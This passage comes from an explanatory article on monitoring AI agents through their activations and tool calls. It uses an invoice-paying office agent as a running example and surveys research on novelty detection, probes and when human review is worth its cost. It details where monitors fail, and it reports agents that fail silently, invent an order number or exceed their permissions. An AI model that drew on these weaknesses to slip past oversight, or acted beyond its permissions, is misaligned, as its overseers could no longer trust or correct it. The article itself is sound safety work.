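Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies in ordinary cases and how the numbers vary together. If there is only one number, D is simply how many standard deviations it is from the average. In the payment example, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

For (2, 2), D² is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, so D is about 2.1. For (2, −2), D² is 15.2/0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. A gate with a threshold of 4 on D would stop only the trainee's payment. Some researchers use D² instead of D, which doesn't change the ranking.

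In a real model, x has thousands of numbers, and none of them has a label such as "amount". The size of x makes Σ hard to estimate. For an activation with 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 4,096 activations. A monitor with fewer examples has to either reduce the activations to a few directions or ignore the correlations.

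### From strange images to strange text

Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the formula to image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. A classifier has to choose one of its known labels for every picture, and it can be very confident about a picture unlike any in its training set. The researchers therefore calculated the average activation for each class of training images, along with one shared Σ, and scored a new image by its distance from the nearest class average instead of by the classifier's confidence.

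In one test, the best earlier method detected 45.6% of images from a different collection while wrongly rejecting 5% of the ordinary ones. The new method detected 90.9% at the same false-alarm rate. But such results depend heavily on refinements to the method. In another test, using the distance at the last layer alone, the new method detected only 54.5% of images from a different collection, compared with 86.6% for the earlier method. Combining several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it raised the new method's detection rate to 96.4%.

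Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the approach to models that write text. One of their models was trained to summarise BBC news articles. They first tried using the probability the model assigned to its own summary, expecting it to be less confident about unfamiliar input. This failed for CNN and Daily Mail articles, about which the model tended to be slightly more confident than about BBC articles (AUROC 0.424). For some CNN articles, its whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

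The Mahalanobis distance of the article's average activation did better, with an AUROC of 0.651. Ren and colleagues then subtracted the distance from a broad background set of web text:

relative score = D²(x, BBC articles) − D²(x, web text).

A positive score means the article fits general web text better than it fits BBC news. Using this score raised the AUROC to 0.828, and a similar score for the model's summary reached 0.958. For online conversations, which differ from news much more obviously, both scores had an AUROC above 0.99.

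In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that having unusual activations is different from being a new kind of input. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had never needed to learn how cats differ from dogs, so their activations overlapped, and no distance formula can recover a difference that is missing from the activations.

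Even when the activations contain the difference, it may be hard to detect among thousands of irrelevant directions. In four larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the novelty in advance, and directions that helped detect one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect.

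The overlap problem is probably less severe in a language model, which must make many more distinctions to predict all kinds of text than a classifier needs for three labels. The problem of irrelevant directions may be worse. An office agent's novelty score might rise sharply when a supplier writes in Portuguese but barely move when two digits of an account number change.

### New compared with what?

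The training data could serve as the reference set for these image classifiers and summarisers, but it is less suitable for a general language model. A model trained on much of the internet has processed invoices, forged invoices and articles about invoice fraud, so almost everything an office receives is of a kind it has processed before. A standard forgery may even be closer to its training data than a genuine invoice from a firm with unusual habits.

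The training data is also impractical to use. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that developers often keep it secret, that running all of it through the model would take too much computation, and that a small sample of such diverse data could easily be biased. They still tried to use novelty detection to catch false answers, reasoning that a classifier given an unknown kind of object has to output one of its known labels, much as a language model makes up an answer.

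They treated each choice of the next token as a classification and adapted two existing scores. One of them is

s = w·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖,

where z is the activation just before the model chooses a token, w holds the weights for the token it ranks first, and μ is the average activation in training. A low average score over the answer suggests that the answer is wrong. Since they couldn't measure μ, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a point they could calculate from the model's weights, where the model is as undecided as possible between all the tokens in its vocabulary.

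On commonsense questions put to a small Llama model, this gave an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.628 using an average measured on similar questions and 0.632 using the model's probability for its own answer. The second score measures how far the activation would have to move before a different token became the most likely, and its best version reached 0.692. Across two models and three sets of reasoning questions, the two scores had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78, while semantic entropy with three samples had AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with answers only a few tokens long.

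For this Llama model, however, the calculated μ is zero. The first score is then w·z/‖z‖, the raw score of the top token divided by the length of the activation, which no longer refers to the training data. It measures how strongly the model favours its next word, so it is closer to confidence than to novelty. We should expect it to have trouble with confident mistakes, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

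A more practical choice is to compare the current job with the agent's own history. The reference set would consist of trusted runs, meaning past runs that turned out well, such as payments that nobody disputed. The score would measure how closely the current job resembles work that this agent has done well in this office. A small packaging firm that the company pays every month would be ordinary by this standard, even if the model knows nothing about it.

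The trusted runs have to come from the same model, too. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, fitted monitors to healthy runs using only outward signs, such as the agent's text, tool calls and response times. The main monitor, when fitted to a Qwen agent and applied to a Llama agent with the same tasks and tools, had an AUROC of 0.527 and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Fitting it to the Llama agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Activations transfer even less easily between models than outward signs do. Those in Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584 numbers and those in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096, so the distance between them can't be measured directly.

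### Customer-service agents that fail silently

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor from trusted runs and tested it on silent failures, in which the agent leaves the task undone but raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. They used τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A program checks the final state of the database, so a fluent reply alone doesn't count as success.

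The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, which attempted 165 tasks four times each. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, and these became the reference set. Before each step, the researchers recorded the activation hₜ at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of its 4,096 numbers over the trusted runs, and scored the step as

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

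where d is 4,096. In words, the score is the typical number of standard deviations by which the numbers in this activation differ from their averages. An ordinary step scores about 1. The score for the run is the highest score of any step, since Naagarajan and Streif reasoned that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. When scoring a successful run, they left it out of the reference set.

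This score ignores correlations. In the payment example, it would be exactly 2 for both the director's payment and the trainee's. It can therefore miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, unless the model has already computed something that reflects the combination.

The table compares the score with simpler ways of detecting failed runs. Text similarity measures how far the agent's messages are from those in trusted runs. The judge is another language model that read the transcript. All figures are AUROCs.

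| Method | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The figures for all runs can mislead because the agent failed 96% of the retail runs but 77% of the airline runs. By my calculation, a rule that flagged every retail run would score about 0.73 without reading anything. The separate retail and airline columns are a fairer test. The activations barely beat counting steps on the airline tasks, but they clearly beat it on the retail tasks, where the length of a run is little help. They also beat text similarity in both columns, but Naagarajan and Streif note that these differences wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they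 made.

Length affects the activation score as well, because a run with more steps has more chances to produce one high value. Controlling for transcript length lowered the AUROC for all runs from 0.787 to 0.679.

Because tasks are repeated, when a successful run is left out of the reference set, other successful attempts at the same task remain and may make the run look more ordinary. The score may therefore partly reflect which tasks are easy for this agent. An office could still use that information, but it doesn't show whether a particular run has gone wrong.

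The activations held up better than the text when the simulated customer changed. When an open model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the AUROC of text similarity fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activations went from 0.781 to 0.810. This matters for an office because it can't control how its suppliers write. The judge was little help because it labeled 99% of the runs failures. It was given only the conversation, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

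The reference set can also be small and contain some failed runs. In an earlier batch of 165 runs, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five trusted runs. It didn't fall even when failed runs made up 30% of the set, because most steps in a failed run are still normal. Both results are slightly inflated, since these tests scored successful runs against a set that could include them. They are still reassuring, because an office will sometimes mistake an undiscovered fraud for a successful payment and add it to the reference set.

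Two of the failures show what each kind of monitor can miss. In a retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had never looked up, #W0000000. Text similarity missed this because the request read like any other exchange, but the activation was far from normal. In an airline run, the agent's only action was to hand the customer to a human. Text similarity caught this from the wording, but the activation was close to those in successful runs.

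No single SAE latent could replace the full distance. Naagarajan and Streif trained 18 sparse autoencoders on the trusted steps and found almost no latents that were active in failed runs and inactive in trusted ones. Each autoencoder's best latent had an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.68. Whether a model recognizes a name may be readable from one direction, but this signal is spread thinly over many. A clerk who received an alert would therefore know that something was unusual but not what it was.

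### Failures without an error, and failures without an action

Many of the failed runs included an error message from a tool, which ordinary software could detect without reading activations. To find out what the monitor adds, Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with such an error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes from two batches. The AUROC of the activations fell to 0.624, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Text similarity scored 0.582, and its interval included 0.5. The researchers call 0.624 "the honest headline" for failures with no surface sign.

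A more important limitation for a gate is that in most of these failures, the agent stopped too early. Replaying the runs showed that the agent took an action that made the correct result unreachable in only 66 of the 596 failures. In the rest, there was no irreversible mistake for a gate to stop.

The earlier batch gives some indication of how the monitor handles wrong actions. Its AUROC was 0.902 for the 82 failures in which the agent called a database-changing tool with the wrong content, and 0.763 for the 62 in which it gave up. These results are encouraging, but the comparison used only 21 successful runs, all of which were part of the reference set they were scored against. Text similarity also did about as well, at 0.938 and 0.750.

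The scores also cover whole runs. A gate can't wait for a run's highest score, because the transfer may happen first, so it would have to use only the steps so far. Whether a detector can judge a single tool call is a separate question.

Even a monitor that ranks runs well can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif combined activations, tool errors and text similarity in one monitor. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, it detected 63% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, it would flag about 32 of them along with 95 good runs, so about one alert in four would be real. If only 10 failed, about one in sixteen would be. The researchers conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review rather than replace the review. A gate that checks every step has even more chances to raise a false alarm.

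### Novelty is neither error nor danger

A more basic objection to this approach is that even a perfect detector of novelty could be a poor detector of mistakes, because new tasks often succeed and routine ones often fail. Among the ten hypothetical payments in the first section, a genuine invoice came from a new courier firm, while the worst fraud used the name of a well-known supplier.

Research on simpler models supports the objection. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared detectors based on the internal features of medical image classifiers with detectors based on the classifiers' confidence. It found that the feature-based detectors were better at spotting unusual images but worse at spotting wrong predictions.

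Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern. For summaries of BBC articles, the novelty score barely correlated with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.26 for the model's own probability. When they added articles and conversations from other sources, the novelty score became the better predictor, at 0.39 against 0.30, and combining the two gave 0.42. So novelty is informative when cases range from routine to strange, but a gate needs another signal to find mistakes among routine cases.

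Their translation model translated legal texts very well, even though these texts came from outside its training set. The novelty score rated them as ordinary (AUROC 0.389), which was wrong about their origin but consistent with the quality of the translations. Legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, so they were not new in the ways that affected translation.

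Confident mistakes on routine tasks are harder for a novelty score to detect. Naagarajan and Streif also tested arithmetic and financial questions, counting wrong answers as silent failures. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across seven combinations of model and question set, and transcript length did better in two of them. In a collection of 604 agent runs labelled safe or unsafe, Dubey's monitor detected 51% of the cases where the agent did more than it should have been allowed to do, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information. A forged invoice that looks routine would fall into the second group.

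A monitor can also make the opposite error and flag a new method that works. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, note that different sequences of actions can complete the same task. They therefore trained a small network on about 80 successful runs to model how activations change from step to step, and scored each new step by how far its activation was from the network's reconstruction. With this method, a step can differ from the average step and still fit the course of the run.

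On failed runs in which people had marked the mistaken steps, the score ranked those steps above the others with an AUROC of 0.629. A standard anomaly detector that looked at each step separately reached 0.589, and GPT-5, reading the transcript, reached 0.515. On a second benchmark with different agents, the score reached 0.758. Taking the order of steps into account seems to help, but 0.629 is too low for deciding whether to block a payment.

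If an agent makes mistakes more often on unfamiliar jobs, a high novelty score is still a good reason to look more closely, even though most of the jobs it flags will be fine. But the score doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. An agent can run a strange search query without harming anything, and it can do damage by deleting the wrong folder even if it deletes folders every day.

An office should check for errors directly where it can. Dubey wrote a simple program that recalculated an agent's totals from the tool results it had received. The program caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. For an invoice, the ledger check described earlier serves the same purpose, and it also shows whether the supplier is new without using activations. A novelty score would be most valuable for situations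 nobody wrote a check for, such as the midnight request, but these are also the hardest to collect for a test.

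## Does the signal work when a model calls tools?

In simple tests, probes separate wrong tool calls from right ones well, with AUROCs of up to 0.97. On longer, office-style jobs, they score only 0.62 to 0.70. Researchers trained these probes on examples of right and wrong calls, so the probes aren't strictly familiarity signals. A pure familiarity signal has a more basic problem, because most of the names in an office's work don't appear in any model's training data.

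### Private names

Think of the customers, colleagues, projects and file names that pass through one company's mail in a day. The unknown-name latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B was active on 53% of new song titles. Suppose it responds to private names at the same rate, and a payment job mentions five of them: the supplier, its contact person, a project, a file and a warehouse. If the names are independent, the chance that at least one activates the latent is 1 − 0.47⁵, or about 98%. A gate that stopped the job whenever any name looked unfamiliar would stop nearly everything, including payments to firms the company has dealt with for years. (A novelty score based on the agent's own past runs avoids this.)

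The model may not need to know the supplier already, because its context (the text it processes before acting) can include the ledger entry, the contract and earlier emails. A new clerk who has never heard of Tarn Hollow Packaging can still copy its account number from the ledger. So an unfamiliarity signal would be much more useful if it fell once the context contained the relevant facts.

There seems to be no published test of whether the signal works when a model calls tools. It would be easy to run one by inventing some suppliers and comparing the score at the last token of each name with and without a ledger extract earlier in the prompt. The extract might lower the score, because attention can carry facts from it to a later mention of the name, or it might not, because the latents reflect what the model learned in training, which the extract doesn't change. If the extract does lower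 the score, a forger might also be able to make an unknown firm look familiar by describing it at length in a forged invoice.

### When the context is right, and when it misleads

The nearest evidence concerns the model's confidence in its answers. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, put questions to three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters under three conditions: with no passage, with a passage containing the right facts, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to mislead. They sampled 15 answers each time and estimated the uncertainty at each token as

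U = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1),

where a₁ to a_K are the K highest raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If the top two scores are 20 and 10, U is 2/32, or about 0.06. If they are 40 and 20, it is about 0.03.

Correct passages corrected many wrong answers and lowered the uncertainty. Misleading passages turned many right answers into wrong ones, but the uncertainty stayed low or fell further. For example, Qwen2.5 7B named Joe Biden when asked who was president of the United States. Given a claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump, with higher scores than before.

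The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. It leaves out questions where the model kept its original answer despite the misleading passage, and it averages the most confident tokens in each answer. Still, a forged invoice is a misleading passage, and these results suggest that the agent could be quite confident about paying it. Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states, and the best had AUROCs of about 0.8 on trivia. But they tested the probes on questions without passages, so the results don't show whether a probe would have flagged the answers that changed because of misleading passages.

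Accurate context seems to make what the model already knew nearly irrelevant. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained one detector of wrong answers for questions without supporting passages and another for questions with them. Both detectors combined activations with other internal signals. In Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.839 without passages and 0.932 with them. The second detector could also use signals recorded before the model had processed the passage. These helped in Qwen, but leaving them out lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006 on any test set, and in Gemma 4 the best combinations didn't use them.

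A detector built for one condition may also do badly in the other. *RAGognizer* (2026) describes a detector trained to find claims that a supplied text doesn't support. On questions with no supplied text, its AUROC was only 0.69. An office agent moves between the two conditions within a job, so it may need one probe to decide whether to look something up and another to check what it does afterwards.

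Another option is to measure whether the context is sufficient. *Knowing When to Stop* (2025) found that probes on some attention heads, mostly in the middle layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, could predict whether the text processed so far contained enough information. This measure suits private names better than a familiarity signal because it depends on the facts in the prompt. But it wouldn't detect a forged invoice, which contains everything the agent needs to make the payment.

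### Flagging invented names as the model writes

An agent can also make up a name itself, as the customer-service agent did when it tried to exchange items from order #W0000000. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model writes it. They asked models for long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for every name, date and citation in the answers and labelled each as supported or not.

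The probe is linear and maps each token's activation in a late layer to a number between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong.

A second version of the probe also adds low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) to the model. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues penalised such changes in some experiments. The table shows results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

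| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The main drawback of the linear probe is that it needs labelled answers, although probes trained on one model's labelled answers often work on another's. The labels are also noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates.

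Private names would cause more trouble because Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as invented if the web search found too little information to judge. A real contact person at a small packaging firm would often get that label, so a probe trained this way might flag real private names along with invented ones. An office would need to label names using its own records instead.

The probes don't target claims that contradict a supplied document, and they can miss errors that connect two real things, such as the right supplier and another firm's account number. We also can't assume that they would work on tool calls. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and a tool call is a different kind of text again. Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they used it to stop the model from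 answering, meaningfully reducing false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones.

### Reading the call before it runs

A tool call is only text until other software executes it, so a gate can wait for the model to finish writing the call and still block it. Waiting helps if the later tokens carry more information, as they do in question answering. In *HALT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted Qwen2.5 7B's errors on trivia with an AUROC of 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 from the answer.

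Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to tool calls in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. They used recorded conversations in which an assistant calls tools to calculate things such as loan payments, body mass index, carbon footprints and discounts. They masked the original call in each conversation and had a model generate one from the rest. After standardising the format, they labelled the new call wrong if its tool name or arguments differed from the original. This produces thousands of labels without human annotators.

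They then took the model's last-layer activations at three positions: the first token of the tool's name, the arguments (averaged over all their tokens), and the closing bracket. In a call such as `loanPayment(amount=8400, years=5)`, these positions cover the choice of tool, the values passed to it, and the finished call. A small neural network used these activations to classify each call as right or wrong.

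| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy if every call is accepted | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 18% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 24% |

The classifier's best accuracy, 86.4%, overstates how well it detects errors, because most of the calls were correct. It missed nearly half of the wrong ones. For Qwen, accepting every call would have been more accurate than using the classifier. The results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411 calls in the dataset, although Healy and colleagues describe training on 60% of them, so these figures may include calls used to train the classifier.

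Repeated sampling did better in the same study. Generating the call three times and checking for agreement detected 79% of GPT-OSS's wrong calls with almost no false alarms, for an accuracy of 95%. Healy and colleagues say their own method has higher recall (detection rate), but the 86% they quote is an average that includes the correct calls. Their method detected 53% of the wrong calls.

### Seven models and three detectors

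Three of the same researchers later joined a larger comparison that found almost the opposite about sampling. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) drew 750 to 1,000 examples for each of seven models from the same collection of conversations. They report AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 for token probabilities and agreement among five samples.

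That range covers three of the five models with reported results. The other two had some higher scores, including 0.672 for token probabilities in Gemma, but two of these were high only because the researchers reversed what the signal meant. For Gemma, agreement scored 0.820 when treated as a sign of a *wrong* call, so a gate that trusted agreement would have scored 0.180. The researchers explain that models can commit confidently to wrong calls, but they don't explain why sampling worked so well in the earlier study. An office should test sampling on its own agent before relying on it.

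Noël and colleagues compared three better detectors. One reads activations at the positions Healy and colleagues used, but in eight layers. The other two use only attention. They treat the tokens as points in a network, with stronger links between tokens that attend more to each other. If W holds the strengths of the links and D the total strength at each token, the matrix

L = D − W

has a second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, that measures how well connected the network is. If the tokens split into two groups with no attention between them, λ₂ is zero. Noël and colleagues associate low values with wrong calls. One attention detector uses λ₂ and four similar measures from each layer separately, while the other summarises how they change across the layers. The figures are AUROCs.

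| Model | Activations | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama 8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

The activation detector worked best in the smallest models, the summarised attention detector at 8 billion parameters, and the layer-by-layer attention detector at 14 billion. Noël and colleagues advise choosing a single detector based on model size and type of attention rather than combining several, which brought no reliable gain.

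The advice about size is stronger than the data support. At 8 billion parameters, the 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 0.778 to 0.911 for activations and 0.831 to 0.935 for the top-scoring method. Among the three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, activations did better in two and attention in one. In a smaller follow-up on Llama models alone, activations scored highest at every size (0.886, 0.919 and 0.916), though the follow-up restricted the attention detectors to eight layers. It seems safer to conclude that activations carry a strong signal about these calls at every size tested, and that the best way to read it varies for unknown reasons.

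### Longer jobs and repeated checks

These conversations are short and mostly involve a single calculation. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step jobs involving office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. On ordinary jobs with no attacker, its probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70 across three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The average entropy of the tokens in the call, which needs no training, scored 0.72 to 0.80, and agreement among four samples scored 0.65 to 0.70. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

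The test put the probes at somewhat of a disadvantage. They used the activation from just before the model began the call, while the entropy came from the call itself. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each step of a job where they could, which left few examples for each. A sensible call could also count as an error if it didn't match the benchmark's reference. Even so, token probabilities did much better here than in most of the models Noël and colleagues tested, so they remain an option for office agents.

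*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) gives an idea of how quickly alarms add up when a monitor checks every step. OpenVLA is a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's success rate in simulation from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren then trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

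Within failed runs, the probe separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Measuring how much the robot's proposed actions disagreed when the image changed slightly gave an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. But when Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per normal run. The warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps, but runs are long enough that this still meant several interruptions in each.

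Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of the 100 runs with normal images. The probe may have reached 0.972 partly by detecting that a run was nearly over, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions, and some failures were timeouts. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. An office can avoid many of the interruptions by checking the score only when the agent proposes a payment or deletion.

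### Malformed calls and calls that shouldn't be made

A payment call can be malformed, for example if it has no account number or names a tool that doesn't exist. It can be well formed but not match the request, as when the agent enters €4,800 instead of €8,400. Or it can match the request and still be a mistake, for example if the invoice is forged.

Ordinary software can catch most malformed calls by comparing them with the tool's specification. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes on 18 models, notes that plausible but wrong values and unnecessary calls are much harder to detect with code. But its main test groups all kinds of error together, as do the studies by Healy and Noël and their colleagues. A high overall score could therefore come partly from detecting errors that a simple format check would have caught.

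All these detectors learned from calls that did or didn't match a reference answer, so they were tested on malformed calls and on well-formed calls that didn't carry out the request correctly. Bhandari and Lingthep also counted unnecessary extra calls as errors, which comes closer to testing whether the agent should act at all. But they counted a call as unnecessary just because it wasn't in the reference solution, and none of these tests measures whether the requested action was itself a bad idea.

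For a coding agent, some of the missing information is in its workspace. *StateMirror* (2026) compares each proposed tool call with the state of the workspace before the call runs, without using activations or further calls to a language model. The equivalent for an office is the ledger check, which can't help with a new supplier because the ledger has no entry to compare.

If someone built a training set from requests like the manager's "please pay this today", the reference answer for the Tarn Hollow invoice would be a transfer of €8,400 to the account printed on it. A detector trained on that label would learn to allow the payment even if the invoice were fake.

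## Which actions should be gated?

An unfamiliarity gate is most useful for actions where a mistake would do moderate harm. Small mistakes do too little harm to justify the effort of the reviews that would prevent them. For actions where a mistake would do the most harm, nobody can show that a familiarity score is accurate enough to justify skipping the review. The range of actions worth gating depends on how much effort a review takes and how well the score separates good actions from bad ones.

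### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the agent is about to make a payment. Let p be the probability that the payment is a mistake and L the loss if it is. Paying without a review then costs pL on average. A review costs c, which covers a clerk's time and the delay. If the clerk catches every mistake and approves every good payment, c is the whole cost of deferring, so the agent should defer when

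pL > c, or p > c/L.

This is Chow's rule from the first section, with c/L as the relative cost λ of declining to decide. If a review costs $5 and a mistake would cost $20, the agent should defer only when a mistake is more than 25% likely. If a mistake would cost $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

Here p has to cover everything that can go wrong, including a forged invoice, so the tool-call detectors in the previous section estimate only part of p.

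Clerks also miss some mistakes. If a clerk catches a share r of them, a review prevents an average loss of rpL, so it is worthwhile when p > c/(rL). If the clerk catches half of them, both thresholds double.

L is the loss that remains after the office tries to fix the mistake, and it can be far less than the invoice amount. Restoring a deleted folder from a backup may take twenty minutes, while deleting the only copy may destroy a year's work. Backups, or a one-day delay before transfers leave the bank, can therefore make an action safe without a detector or a gate.

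### Why the largest payments need a person every time

Suppose the office wants the agent to make $20,000 payments without review whenever they look familiar. It needs evidence that fewer than one in 4,000 of these familiar-looking payments are mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of n payments in a row without a mistake would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the office needs this chance to be at most 5%:

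(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Loss from a mistake | Error rate at which a $5 review breaks even | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | 11 |
| $200 | 2.5% | 119 |
| $2,000 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| $20,000 | 0.025% | 11,982 |

An office that makes 20 such payments a week would need more than eleven years to collect about 12,000 of them. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 19,000. The trials also have to resemble the payments the office wants to exempt. Thousands of correctly paid phone bills are weak evidence about large transfers, which fraudsters have more reason to target. An undiscovered fraud would also count as a success.

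The office still needs about 4,000 error-free trials to get its estimate of p down to 0.025%, even if it drops the 95% confidence requirement and uses only a best estimate, which is all the deferral rule needs. This assumes the office starts out treating every error rate as equally likely, so its estimate after n error-free trials is 1/(n + 2).

The most serious actions therefore need a review however familiar they look. The €8,400 Tarn Hollow invoice is probably one of them, because a €5 review is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.06%. The same is true of an €8,400 bill from the electricity company. A familiarity score could still influence how thorough the review is. For example, if phoning the supplier costs €40, the call is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake after the ordinary review is still above about 0.5%.

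### Where the gate changes the decision

A gate sorts actions into those that look familiar and those that don't. Call the error rates in the two groups p_fam and p_unfam. If c/L is below both rates, the office should review everything, and if it is above both, it should review nothing. The gate changes the decision only when c/L lies between them, which means

c/p_unfam < L < c/p_fam.

Naagarajan and Streif's combined monitor, which detects 63% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate, shows roughly how wide this band can be. If 5% of jobs fail, about 25% of the jobs it flags are failures, compared with 2.1% of those it passes. When a review costs $5, the monitor would therefore change the decision only for losses between about $20 and $236. If 1% of jobs fail, the band moves up to between about $84 and $1,200.

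These amounts are only illustrative, because a payment gate would have different error rates. But the ratio of the band's top to its bottom is always p_unfam/p_fam, which is about 12 to 14 here. The band widens as the detector improves and disappears if the two rates are equal, which would make the detector useless. The calculation also assumes that the office knows both rates, which requires setting the threshold from its own data.

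### How a confidence score does as the risk rises

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, tested whether a confidence score read from a model's internals could decide when to execute a tool call. They started with a more general version of the deferral rule, which gives a value to each of four outcomes: executing a correct call (tp), executing a wrong one (fp), holding back a wrong one (tn) and holding back a correct one (fn). The agent should execute the call if its confidence is above

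τ = (tn − fp) / [(tp − fn) + (tn − fp)].

For the invoice agent, a correct payment costs nothing extra, a wrong one costs L, and deferring a payment costs c whether or not it is correct. Setting tp = 0, fp = −L and tn = fn = −c gives τ = 1 − c/L. The agent should pay if its confidence that the payment is correct is at least τ, and defer if the probability of error, p, is greater than c/L.

Subramani and colleagues used the logit lens to get a confidence score. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into text as if that layer were the last. When a small Llama model is asked for the chance of rain in Sydney, its early layers give gibberish, later ones give fragments such as "weather" and "Australia", and the last layer gives the finished call. The researchers reasoned that a call that takes shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last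 few layers.

They therefore measured how similar each layer's text was to the finished call. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, combined these similarities with the probability the model gave to its own call. They trained it on 1,500 queries that required one of 50 tools and tested it on another 750. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

Their measure of success, expected tool-calling utility, gives the agent one point for a correct call and none for holding back. It subtracts 1/9 of a point for a wrong call at low risk, one point at medium risk and nine points at high risk. The table shows the average points per call for Llama 3 8B. Its second column lists, for each level of risk, the loss that would justify the same threshold if a review cost $5.

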